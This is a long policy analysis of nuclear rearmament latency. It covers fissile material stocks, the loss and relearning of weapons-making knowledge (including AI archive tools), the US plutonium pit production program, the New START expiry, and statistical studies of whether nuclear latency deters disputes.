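A nuclear power that disarmed could skip enrichment if it kept the material from its old warheads. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives world stocks at the start of 2025. The last row converts the stocks available for weapons into a number of weapons, using IAEA benchmarks that overstate how much material an experienced nuclear power would need for each one.

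| | Highly enriched uranium (tons) | Separated plutonium (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 1,240 | 570 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Of the unavailable stock, under safeguards or monitoring | about 10 | 165 |
| Weapons' worth in the available stock | about 40,000 | about 17,500 |

The material available for weapons would support several times the world's current total of about 12,200 warheads. Russia has about 88 tons of the available plutonium and the United States has 38.4 tons. The United States has another 49.4 tons that it has declared surplus to military needs, most of it still in the form of weapon components.

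Storing fissile material does little to lengthen rearmament latency, because the material decays so slowly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 lasts far longer. According to Goldston, the IAEA estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium gas into finished metal parts in one to three weeks. A state that had kept the metal parts would skip that step, and its rearmament latency would depend on how quickly it could assemble the warheads and whether it had missiles or aircraft to carry them.

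Stored fissile material is already an option for rebuilding arsenals. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia promised not to use some of their plutonium and uranium for weapons, and eliminated part of it. But Russia formally left its plutonium disposal agreement with the United States in October 2025. According to Kristensen and Korda, a Russian law of that month may also have renounced an older pledge covering 25 tons of plutonium from weapons, enough for about 3,000 weapons by the IAEA's benchmark. The United States ended its program to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. France has said it will use material from its 1990s reductions to make new weapons as needed.

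Uranium is easier than plutonium to make unusable for weapons. Mixing weapons-grade uranium with natural or depleted uranium undoes the enrichment, so a state would have to enrich it again. Mixing plutonium with other substances makes it harder to recover, but a chemical plant could still extract it because the plutonium itself is unchanged. Burning plutonium as reactor fuel is more thorough but slow, and fuel plants that handle plutonium have their own dangers.

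Diluting uranium would cause little delay if the owner kept a large enrichment industry. In the table of cascades, a state with 100 cascades would need 25 more days per weapon if its uranium had been diluted to the natural level, but only 2.5 more days if it had been diluted to 20 percent enrichment. A state with China's planned capacity would need about four hours per weapon even from natural uranium, not counting the time to adapt its plants.

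Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how much weapons uranium it would have to dispose of. Kristensen and Korda estimate the stock at 672 tons, give or take 120 tons, and that margin of error alone corresponds to more than 4,000 weapons. They estimate France's stock at 25 tons, but note a 2014 analysis that puts it between 6 and 10. Herman Kahn worried that a rival might hide 20 warheads in a disarmed world. Twenty uranium weapons would need about half a ton of material, less than a thousandth of Russia's stock. Inspectors with access to production records and old plants could reduce the uncertainty, but probably not to a thousandth of the stock.

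### Keeping nuclear latency long

Controls on fissile material lengthen rearmament latency only if they leave the state with neither the material nor the means to make it quickly. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tons of separated plutonium. Of this, 8.6 tons is in Japan under IAEA safeguards, enough for about 1,000 weapons at the IAEA's benchmark. If Japan took that plutonium for weapons, inspectors would probably notice quickly, which would shorten the detection delay, *d*. But inspection would not lengthen the rearmament time, *a*, because Japan would already have the plutonium.

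Von Hippel and Takubo propose a global ban on separating plutonium for any purpose, together with IAEA safeguards on all civilian plutonium and on weapons plutonium that states no longer use. They argue that separation no longer makes economic sense, because the fast breeder reactors that were supposed to need the plutonium proved expensive and unreliable while uranium stayed cheap. A ban would lengthen latency most in countries that have no separated plutonium yet, because a state that broke it would first have to build and run a reprocessing plant. Governments that already have stocks would also have to get rid of them.

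Uranium is harder to control than plutonium because most power reactors need enriched uranium and the enrichment industry is expanding. A country with no enrichment plants and no fissile material could plausibly still need a year or more to build a nuclear weapon, even if automated factories let it rebuild its conventional arsenal in weeks. Robots that could build centrifuge plants quickly would shorten that year, and inspectors would then have to monitor centrifuge factories as closely as uranium.

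Controlling fissile material would lengthen latency much less for the present nuclear powers. To give their rivals a year of warning, they would have to eliminate the material from old warheads, account for it almost perfectly, and shrink or share the enrichment plants that fuel their reactors. Russia has left its disposal agreement, France intends to reuse its old material, and China will soon have three new enrichment plants.

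## Whether weapons knowledge can be lost, and what changes when it is software

A disarmed nuclear power that kept its fissile material would still need people who know how to turn it into weapons. Some disarmament advocates hope this knowledge will fade with disuse, so that rearming takes longer each year. Schell assumed it would not fade, since his weaponless deterrence depends on knowledge that nobody can erase. How much knowledge a state loses depends on whether that knowledge is written down or held only by the people who do the work.

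### The case for forgetting

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building the bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice. Following them, Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* defines explicit knowledge as whatever people can state in words or symbols and therefore copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been stated this way, and perhaps cannot be. If designers stop work and train no successors, their tacit knowledge is lost when they die, and a state that wanted the weapons back would have to go through something like the original invention again.

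Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, summarized their evidence from history and interviews for newspaper readers. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the first one. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the main American design laboratories, were emphatic in interviews that computer simulations had not replaced human judgment.

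The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country devastated by war also had to produce the plutonium. The interviews are also weak evidence, because designers have an interest in believing that they are hard to replace. But the laboratories were running short of experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen. Ford reports that in the late 1990s about 60 percent of the designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65, so most would reach normal retirement age within 15 years. In 2005 Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes American warheads, said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that one bus could carry everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service.

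### What three physicists did with open sources

An American experiment of the 1960s suggests that a state could relearn the basics without any of these people. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment, reports that the laboratory kept the team away from its own designers. The physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

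By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. They later learned that it would have worked, with an explosive force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Nobody built the device, so the experiment tested only the design work. The physicists assumed that the country would have explosives plants, workshops and a reactor complex with several hundred staff, and plutonium was the main expense. James Frank, the experienced Livermore designer who compiled their report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The team thought its design was credible without a test explosion, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

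Even so, the result counts against the idea that judgment in weapons design can be learned only by working with experienced designers. The three learned enough of it from published work, only two decades after the first bomb. This is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi, who accept that someone willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device fairly quickly. A country can therefore forget how to build its most refined weapons, but it would probably still know how to build a crude one.

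### How the United States relearned Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. When the NNSA began planning to refurbish the warhead in 2000, it no longer knew how to make the material. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. The NNSA had also dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot plant.

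The agency anticipated the problem and allowed two years for relearning. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, practice on the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an easier substitute. The new plant started about a year late, partly because officials and the contractor disagreed about safety rules. The agency stopped work on the pilot plant in 2003 when it moved the money elsewhere, and it put off the substitute until 2007. In March 2007 it found problems with its final batches of Fogbank, and a crash effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

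GAO found that solving the production problems accounted for only $22 million of the $69 million overrun, though people often cite the full amount as the price of lost knowledge. Another $23 million was spent on the substitute and $24 million on keeping an idle assembly plant ready. GAO also notes that the new plant was delayed by a year, almost exactly as long as the warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes from the audit that bad planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff.

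Ford recounts that the engineers who finally made good Fogbank did not at first know what had fixed it. Later study showed that the old process had accidentally added an impurity that improved the material, while the modern process had produced bad batches by making it too pure. The original workers had apparently never known this, so they could not have written it down or taught it to an apprentice, and keeping them on might not have helped if the ingredients had changed.

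Even good records might not have made relearning fast. The United States stopped making plutonium cores in 1989, when it closed its Rocky Flats plant, whose staff had documented every process in detail. Los Alamos delivered its first replacement core in 2003, and the core passed quality review only in 2007. The laboratory had to meet stricter safety rules, use a different manufacturing method and show without a test explosion that the core would work. An expert told Ford that the country could do this after ten years "but it was really hard", and wondered about a gap of 20 or 50 years.

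Both cases involved exact replacements for parts of a sophisticated weapon, under peacetime rules. A government in a hurry might waive some of the rules and choose a simpler warhead. Fogbank is therefore better evidence of how long a country would take to recover its modern arsenal than of how soon it could have its first few bombs.

### When the knowledge is a file

Weapons designs, process instructions and simulation programs can be stored as files and copied at almost no cost. Los Alamos can now search more than two million weapons documents with one tool. If each took up five megabytes, the whole collection would fit on a single large hard drive. The programs are smaller still, and in 1995 a modern American weapons code had up to a million lines. The main obstacle to using such a code elsewhere was that it ran on the world's most powerful supercomputer, which was slower than a single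 graphics processor is today.

Deleting weapons software is much harder to prove than dismantling weapons. Inspectors checking a country's weapons uranium can compare what its plants produced with what remains, and even the large uncertainty about Russia's stock has an upper limit. Copying a file uses up no material, so inspectors have no total to check against. A dishonest government only has to keep one copy, and even an honest government might fail to find them all. Suppose that a program's files exist in 500 places, including backups and contractors' computers, and that a search has a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is less than 1 percent.

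AI makes weapons knowledge even harder to delete. A model trained on weapons documents retains some of their contents, so a government would have to delete every copy of the model as well as the documents. If general AI systems can do the work of good young physicists, they could also repeat much of the Nth Country Experiment from open literature, even if the secret files were destroyed.

Governments in a disarmed world would probably also keep some weapons knowledge on purpose. Ford points out that weapons experts may be indispensable for recognizing that another country has begun to rearm. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 reflected this view and would have had its international authority do research on atomic explosives so that nobody else could get ahead of it.

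MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge covers both what nobody has written down and what nobody could write down. Automated production would greatly shrink the first part. Most of the skill in a difficult weld stays in the hands of the person who makes it, but a robot's movements, temperatures and corrections can go into a log that another robot of the same type can use. The recorded skill would not be lost when workers retire or weaken over twenty years of disarmament, as long as someone kept the file and a machine that could run it.

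Keeping weapons knowledge in files could make disarmament safer in one respect. Ford worried that countries would forget at different rates, leaving one able to rearm while the others struggled. Mazarr thought this was easy to manage, because a difference of a few hundred weapons would not give anyone a disarming first strike. Ford replied that a few hundred weapons could matter a lot, and that a Fogbank-type problem could delay one side by months or years. If every country kept good files, these gaps would narrow. But a country with automated factories could use its files much faster than one without.

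### What AI has taken over so far

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, an AI tool for searching its classified archive, in the spring issue of its magazine. The program's manager calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents. Older scanning software often misread the documents, so the index was poor. Newer software rescanned them, and language models wrote summaries and picked out keywords for experts to review. Terrier answers a question by finding the relevant documents instead of writing its own general reply.

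Terrier deals with explicit knowledge, but it has a consequence that the argument about forgetting does not account for. A record that nobody can find is nearly useless, but AI can make it useful again decades later. A country's weapons knowledge could therefore grow after disarmament without new weapons research.

The same issue of the magazine stresses mentoring and deliberately passing on tacit knowledge that manuals and databases do not contain. Physical work at the laboratory also remains slow. One test of mock weapon components, begun in 2017, took eight years to carry out because of setbacks. This is weak evidence about how much skill AI could eventually replace, since a laboratory has reasons to praise both its new software and its staff. But it does show that one of the best-equipped weapons laboratories in the world, which also runs OpenAI's models on a supercomputer, still relies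 on people for hands-on work.

Simulation has replaced some practical knowledge, though less than planners hoped. When the NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb in the 2000s, it assumed that computer modeling would be enough to get a component right and left no time for failed tests, but GAO found that some tests did fail. In 2000, computer models could not show whether a substitute for the material Fogbank would work in the same way. By 2007 they had improved enough to give officials much more confidence in the substitute, which gave the United States an alternative to a material it was struggling to make.

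Anduril's largely hand-built aircraft and the trouble technicians had with the Navy's hypersonic missile show that, in 2026, people still discover much of how to make a new weapon while making it. Neither factory relied on robots for the difficult work, so these cases don't show whether robots could learn the same things. AI would probably need to make its own early mistakes on real parts, but it could make many of them at once, and every later factory could start from the results.

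The Fogbank problem might be quicker to solve in an automated factory, because sensors could record the composition of every ingredient and AI could compare good batches with bad ones. But a file can reproduce a process only if the new plant and materials match the old ones in every way that matters, and nobody knows in advance which differences matter. A new supplier or a cleaner ingredient could still spoil the product, and the factory's operators would find out only by making and testing a batch.

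### Irreversibility as cost and time

According to a University of York project, governments made irreversibility a formal principle of nuclear disarmament at the 2000 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did not settle what it required. *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025), from Wilton Park, a British conference center that has held a series of meetings on the question, describes the principle as underdeveloped.

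Irreversible nuclear disarmament, taken literally, is impossible. In New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford calls it a fiction because states can rebuild anything they once built, and much more easily now that everyone knows it is possible. The Soviet experience suggests that this knowledge saves less time than he implies, but he is right that it rules out permanent disarmament.

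Most specialists therefore treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. VERTIC's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2011) places disarmament measures on a spectrum from easy to hard to reverse. It also separates irreversibility from verification, since inspectors can confirm that a weapon has been dismantled without making it harder to reassemble. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, from the Vienna research center VCDNP, estimates how hard nine activities on the path to disarmament would be to reverse and to verify. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a state has to "unmake" a whole system of materials, institutions, skills and beliefs about what the weapons are for. Losing tacit knowledge is one part of this.

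Arms-control specialists have often hoped to make rebuilding a weapon at least as slow and expensive as making a new one. That goal loses much of its value when new weapons can be made quickly. Suppose a country that kept its missile-making skills could rebuild its missiles in two years, and one that lost them would need six. The loss of skills then gives rivals four more years of warning. If stored files and automated factories cut both times to three months, the second country still meets the goal, because rebuilding takes it as long as starting from nothing, but its rivals get less than three months of warning. A better test is whether rebuilding takes longer than rivals need to detect it and respond.

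Lost skills add little delay if the country can relearn them while it waits for fissile material. Forgetting would matter most for the former nuclear powers, because they might already have the material, but they also have the best archives.

### What disarmament can still make hard to reverse

If knowledge lasts, the most dependable delays are physical, such as the time a state needs to make fissile material or replace a specialized plant it has demolished. Conventional weapons may involve fewer such delays.

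Political commitments can also make disarmament last, but governments are reluctant to bind themselves completely. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes how negotiators want lasting progress yet usually include withdrawal clauses, so that their governments can respond to new threats and their legislatures will approve the treaty. A country with slow factories still needs years to rearm after it withdraws. If faster factories shorten that time enough, the treaty's notice period might be most of the warning that its rivals get.

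Recent practice is the part of weapons knowledge that can still fade. A process that worked ten years ago may fail with new machines and suppliers, and a country can't be sure its files still work until it makes and tests a trial batch. A treaty could ban trial production and testing even though it couldn't enforce a ban on files. Tests of large weapons are visible from outside, but a small trial batch in an ordinary factory would be much harder to notice. Good simulations would also reduce the number of trials needed, so such a ban would probably delay the most complex weapons much more than simple drones.

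## The United States plan to rely on production capacity instead of stored warheads

Since the 1990s, American governments have planned to store fewer spare nuclear warheads and rely more on plants that could make new ones. This plan is the best-documented attempt by a nuclear power to replace weapons with the capacity to build them. It is only a partial test of Schell's idea, because the United States kept thousands of finished warheads throughout. But officials had to decide how far production capacity could replace stored warheads, and then try to build that capacity.

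### From spare warheads to plants

After the START treaty of 1991, the United States cut its deployed forces but kept a large reserve of warheads in storage. The Clinton administration made this official in its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy. Under the "lead and hedge" strategy, which Ford traces through later administrations, the country would lead in reductions but keep spare warheads, and the missiles and bombers to carry them, in case threats grew. The spares also insured against technical failure, since warheads of one type could replace those of another type found to be faulty.

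Production capacity could also serve as a hedge, alongside stored warheads. In 1990 the defense consultants Ted Gold and Rich Wagner argued that a proven ability to produce a weapon was "a product in its own right", because it could discourage rivals from building up. They suggested keeping small standing forces and developing additional weapons until they were a set time from deployment, then holding them at that stage.

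The George W. Bush administration applied similar reasoning to warheads. It wanted a "responsive infrastructure" of laboratories and plants that could design and make warheads when a new threat or fault appeared. In September 2008 the Departments of Energy and Defense wrote in a joint paper that the country would gradually rely more on this infrastructure and less on stored warheads, but would have to keep enough spares until the infrastructure was working. The Obama administration repeated the plan in its 2010 review, promising further cuts to the reserve "as critical infrastructure is restored and modernized", so delays to the plants would also delay those cuts.

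The Trump administration's 2018 review called for the capacity to make at least 80 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, a year by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Do We Need Plutonium Pits*. Congress had already told the NNSA to demonstrate that it could make 80 a year, and in 2019 it required the agency to produce that many by 2030, according to Weiner (2020). The Biden administration's 2022 review removed hedging against an uncertain future from the official roles of nuclear weapons but kept the production program.

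By 2026, a program that officials had once justified as a way to store fewer warheads had become mainly a way to build new ones. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) describes a February memo in which David Beck, the NNSA's head of defense programs, asked Los Alamos for 60 pits a year by the end of 2028 and the ability to make 100. He also wanted at least two new kinds of weapon by then. The first new pits are for the W87-1, a new warhead for the Sentinel missile.

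### Making pits again

During the Cold War the United States could make hundreds of pits a year, according to The War Zone's *First Plutonium Pit for Nuclear Warhead Produced in the U.S.*. Production ended in 1989, when the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant over environmental crimes. The government later demolished the plant. Los Alamos spent years requalifying a single type of pit, then made pits for the W88 warhead from 2007 to 2011. The laboratory's plutonium building then closed for several years after staff mishandled plutonium rods while arranging them for a photograph. The NNSA accepted the next pit for the stockpile in October 2024.

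Outsiders don't know how many pits have followed. The NNSA and Los Alamos had told Congress to expect 10 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). In January 2026 the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said it had exceeded all its objectives but that he couldn't give a number, because anyone could add up the yearly figures to learn how many W87-1 warheads exist (ExchangeMonitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 4*). In April the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a congressional committee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026, *EnergySec*). He set a goal of 100 pits during the current administration, or about 36 a year over the time it had left.

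This secrecy sits badly with Fuhrmann's condition that rivals must know about a capacity for it to deter them.

The schedule has changed repeatedly. The Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group that opposes the program, lists the official commitments in *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025), the source of the entries for 2022 and 2023 below.

| Date of plan | Goal |
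|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 pits a year by 2030, from two sites |
| March 2022 | Los Alamos makes its first pit in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 30 in 2026 |
| March 2023 | Los Alamos reaches a basic capacity of 30 a year in late 2030, with a 50 percent chance of making that many in any given year |
| April 2024 | Los Alamos makes 30 a year by December 2028 |
| February 2026 | Los Alamos makes 60 a year by the end of 2028 |

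The second site is the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, where the NNSA wants to make at least 50 pits a year and perhaps 125. It was supposed to cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the estimate was over $22 billion and the completion date was September 2035, which officials told GAO might slip again. In October the agency set a formal baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). The NNSA has acknowledged that it can't meet the 2030 deadline with two sites.

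Los Alamos could in principle make 80 plutonium pits a year alone, but the NNSA's draft environmental study, as quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, describes that rate as "not considered sustainable for long periods". The agency did the study because a judge ruled in September 2024 that it had not properly examined the environmental effects of using two sites.

A warhead also needs parts other than its pit. The NNSA began planning a new uranium plant at its Y-12 site in Tennessee in 2004 and now expects it to be fully working in 2034, at a cost of $10.35 billion. Until then, according to GAO, workers will use a 1945 building that predates modern safety codes. A new lithium plant at Y-12 is about six years late and may cost more than $6 billion, up from an original estimate of at most $1.5 billion. Delays at either plant could hold up new warheads even if Los Alamos made enough pits.

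Some of the work has gone better. In September 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced that Y-12 had finished a set of components for the B61-13 bomb seven months early. Two months later, NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) reported that the country could again make a specialized material used in its warheads. The bomb components came from a production line that was already running, but making the material required reviving a line that had lapsed for two decades.

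The known AI projects at the two pit sites don't make pits. At Los Alamos, the Terrier tool searches old weapons documents. At Savannah River, the NNSA chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for an AI data center with two gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). AI might still help with some causes of delay. Savannah River has struggled to hire qualified design engineers, and its contractor has delivered design packages late. Los Alamos has had trouble getting gloveboxes, the sealed boxes in which workers handle plutonium. Better design software and automated workshops could plausibly shorten these delays, though not the legal and budget ones.

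### Redeploying a warhead and making one

The United States can rearm much faster with stored warheads than by producing new ones. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed. Most of the other 1,930 are stored so that crews can put them back on missiles and aircraft, which is called uploading.

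Crews could arm bombers within hours or days. Missiles take longer because crews have to work through the silos one by one, and submarines have to come into port. Uploading the whole force would probably take months to a few years.

The next table shows how long the United States would need to make 1,930 pits from scratch, counting from the day a plant reached each production rate.

| Pits a year | Where the rate comes from | Years to make 1,930 |
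|---|---|---|
| 30 | Los Alamos goal of April 2024 | 64 |
| 60 | Los Alamos goal of February 2026 | 32 |
| 80 | Legal requirement | 24 |
| 205 | Largest output under study, 80 at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River | 9 |

To match a two-year upload, the plants would need to make about 965 pits a year, 12 times the legal requirement of 80. That requirement was therefore never large enough to replace the whole reserve as a hedge against a rival's build-up.

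Production capacity is better suited to the reserve's other purpose, insurance against a technical fault. If a fault disabled the warheads on all 400 Minuteman missiles, plants making 80 pits a year could replace them in five years. Stored warheads of another type could replace them much sooner, although they might have a fault of their own.

The United States also has a middle option, because it has kept thousands of pits from dismantled warheads. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Explosive Cores for Nuclear Weapons Unnecessary, Scientists Say*, the physicist Dylan Spaulding argues that the NNSA should look into reusing these pits before making new ones. Reuse would avoid the slowest step, making new pits, though engineers would still have to certify each old pit for use in a new warhead.

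The stockpile has shrunk by about 1,400 warheads since 2009, when the government counted 5,113. Officials evidently judged that they could manage with a smaller reserve, even though no plant was ready to replace the warheads they retired.

### After New START

The New START treaty, in force for 15 years, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules, but did not limit warheads in storage. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. American officials later judged that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit in 2024, perhaps going slightly over at times.

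In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it ended if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded "like a good idea", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But his government never accepted the offer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

Russia and the United States can now add warheads to their deployed weapons. Russia could add hundreds and increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates. Each of the 400 American Minuteman missiles carries one warhead. A Trident submarine missile can carry up to 14, depending on the type, but has often carried fewer because of the treaty. The Air Force says it is ready to put more warheads on Minuteman and to restore nuclear weapons to the 30 B-52 bombers that lost them, according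 to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Some Minuteman missiles would first need refitting with a part that can release several warheads.

In the first months after the treaty expired, neither government announced an upload. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on February 11 that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did. An American official said the United States would expand its forces only "if directed by the President", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Another official denied that the two sides had a "gentlemen's agreement" to respect the old limits. In March the Air Force test-launched a Minuteman with two reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, for the first time in years, according to GlobalMilitary.net's *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*.

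Neither country has rushed to upload warheads, which is mild evidence that two states can hold back even when both could break out quickly. Each can match the other, as Schell and Kahn expected. But the clear record covers only a few months, and a few hundred extra warheads matter much less to these two countries than they would to disarmed ones.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told senators in February that Russia could quickly get ahead of the United States in a race to upload warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Mazarr's worry about unequal reaction times therefore applies even to countries that already have the warheads and only have to load them.

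### Was it money and will, or decay?

One explanation for the slow return of American pit production is that the government didn't make it a high priority. Weiner found that the NNSA postponed or abandoned several earlier plans for a Los Alamos plant because the justification was unclear, money was short, or both. The justification was weak because the old pits were lasting well. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last at least 100 years, and those in the stockpile are now about 37 to 48 years old. JASON's latest study, in 2025, again found no imminent risk from aging, according to Spaulding and Asplund (2026) in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*. With thousands of working pits, the United States could reasonably delay building a factory to make more.

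But the government has wanted new pits since 2018 and has paid for them. The Energy Department asked for about $1.4 billion for 2021, $570 million more than the year before. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, it had spent $13 billion at Los Alamos and $5 billion at Savannah River by October 2025. Six years passed between the 2018 review and the first accepted pit, and the legal target is still years away. Lack of money and will can explain why the United States did little before 2018, but it is a much weaker explanation for the delays since then.

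The other explanation is that production capacity decays when it is not used. The NNSA writes that production capabilities "atrophied in the post-Cold War era". The best evidence is Los Alamos, which made pits for the stockpile until 2011 and then needed 13 years to make another. The long safety shutdown caused part of that gap, and criticality officers, who prevent accidental chain reactions, resigned during it. The agency also needs to train a new workforce. It planned a training center at Savannah River with copies of the main plant's equipment, and the estimated cost rose from $370 million to over $2 billion before officials relaxed some of the requirements. The trouble with the warhead material Fogbank had a similar cause.

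The two explanations are hard to separate because each reinforces the other. A government has little reason to pay for a plant whose product it doesn't need, and a plant without money loses its staff and suppliers. Some of the delay is also unrelated to lost skills. GAO blames much of it on poor management by contractors and rising prices for equipment and materials, which affect many new factories.

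Progress toward the 2028 goals will help show which explanation matters more. If Los Alamos goes from a production rate that had "just begun" in April 2026 to 60 pits a year by the end of 2028, a determined government will have rebuilt much of its capacity in under three years. Spaulding and Asplund expect the rush to endanger workers and raise costs, and they see no need for it. The NNSA's earlier forecasts also give little reason for confidence. Either way, the government has not been able to predict its own rearmament latency to within several years, even with full access to its plants, and a rival estimating it from outside would do worse.

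The Department of Energy (2026) seems to accept that unused capacity decays. Under one option in its environmental study, Savannah River would make all the pits while Los Alamos stayed on standby, making just enough to keep its staff competent. That is a sensible way to keep a plant ready, but a country that had given up nuclear weapons would have to keep making small numbers of pits to preserve its capacity to rearm. Pits are the part that negotiators of a disarmament treaty would most want to ban.

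## Statistical studies of whether nuclear latency prevents conflict

Countries that could build nuclear weapons but have none provide a better test of whether capacity deters attack than the American production program does. More than 30 countries have had this ability, called nuclear latency, at some time, which is enough for political scientists to compare their conflicts with those of other states.

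Some researchers found that other governments threaten or attack states with nuclear latency less often, while others found no difference. Fuhrmann, whose 2024 book has the strongest research design, found that latency helps a state unless it is racing for a bomb, in which case latency harms it.

### Do latent states face fewer disputes?

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries began building between 1939 and 2012. Fuhrmann and Tkach checked all 69 countries that had ever built a research reactor and included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. The list has 241 plants in 31 countries.

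Fuhrmann and Tkach then took every pair of countries in every year from 1945 to 2000 and asked whether one had started a militarized dispute with the other by being the first to threaten or use force. Each pair appears twice, since either country could start a dispute. They used an existing statistical model of such disputes, which accounts for factors such as distance, military power and alliances, and added whether each country had a working plant but no nuclear weapons.

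A latent country was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute than a similar country without a plant. This difference remained when the model included active weapons programs. Latent countries were also 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that link disappeared when the model included weapons programs. The authors called their findings "far from definitive" and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference.

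Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Counting only violent disputes, they found no significant link between latency and being a target. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes, and they were no better at extracting concessions. They expected latency to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 nuclear deal. The strikes of June 2025 fit that forecast, but they also fit Fuhrmann's theory that latency is dangerous for a state whose rivals suspect it of racing to build a bomb.

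Benjamin Jones, Eleonora Mattiacci and Timothy Nordstrom (*Conflict Management and Peace Science*, 2023) tested whether the effect of latency depends on a country's leader. They scored national leaders from 1939 to 2004 as more dovish or more hawkish, and studied individual countries rather than pairs of countries. Among countries without latency, hawks started more disputes than doves. Among latent countries there was no clear difference, and latent countries started more disputes than other countries under both kinds of leader. Latency had no significant effect on how often a country was targeted. They suggest that latency may embolden doves, while other governments take more care to avoid trouble with latent hawks. Their estimates for latent countries are very uncertain, though, so the study could have missed a real difference between hawks and doves.

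*When personalism matters* (2024), which appeared in print in *Cooperation and Conflict* in March 2026, attributes latent countries' aggression to personalist dictators, rulers whom no party, army or legislature can restrain. It re-examines pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000. Latent countries were about 40 percent more likely to start disputes, but the increase was statistically significant only for regimes well toward the personalist end of the scale. In one robustness check, this result narrowly missed even the loosest usual standard of significance. Latent countries were also less likely to be targets of disputes, as Fuhrmann and Tkach had found.

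These percentages apply to very small probabilities. In the 2024 study, the chance that an average country starts a dispute with a particular other country in a given year rises from about 0.015 percent to 0.021 percent if the first country is latent. Across 150 other countries, that adds one dispute in about 110 years. Most pairs of countries are far apart and have no reason to fight, so the effect matters mainly between neighbors and rivals. If a hostile neighbor had a 5 percent chance of starting a dispute each year, a 40 percent reduction would lower it to 3 percent, or one fewer dispute every 50 years.

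| Study | Disputes counted | Latent states as targets | Latent states as initiators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Any threat or use of force | Nearly 40 percent less likely | No robust effect |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Violent disputes | No significant effect | More likely |
| Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom | Any, with violent disputes as a check | No significant effect | More likely |
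| *When personalism matters* | Any threat or use of force | Less likely | About 40 percent more likely |

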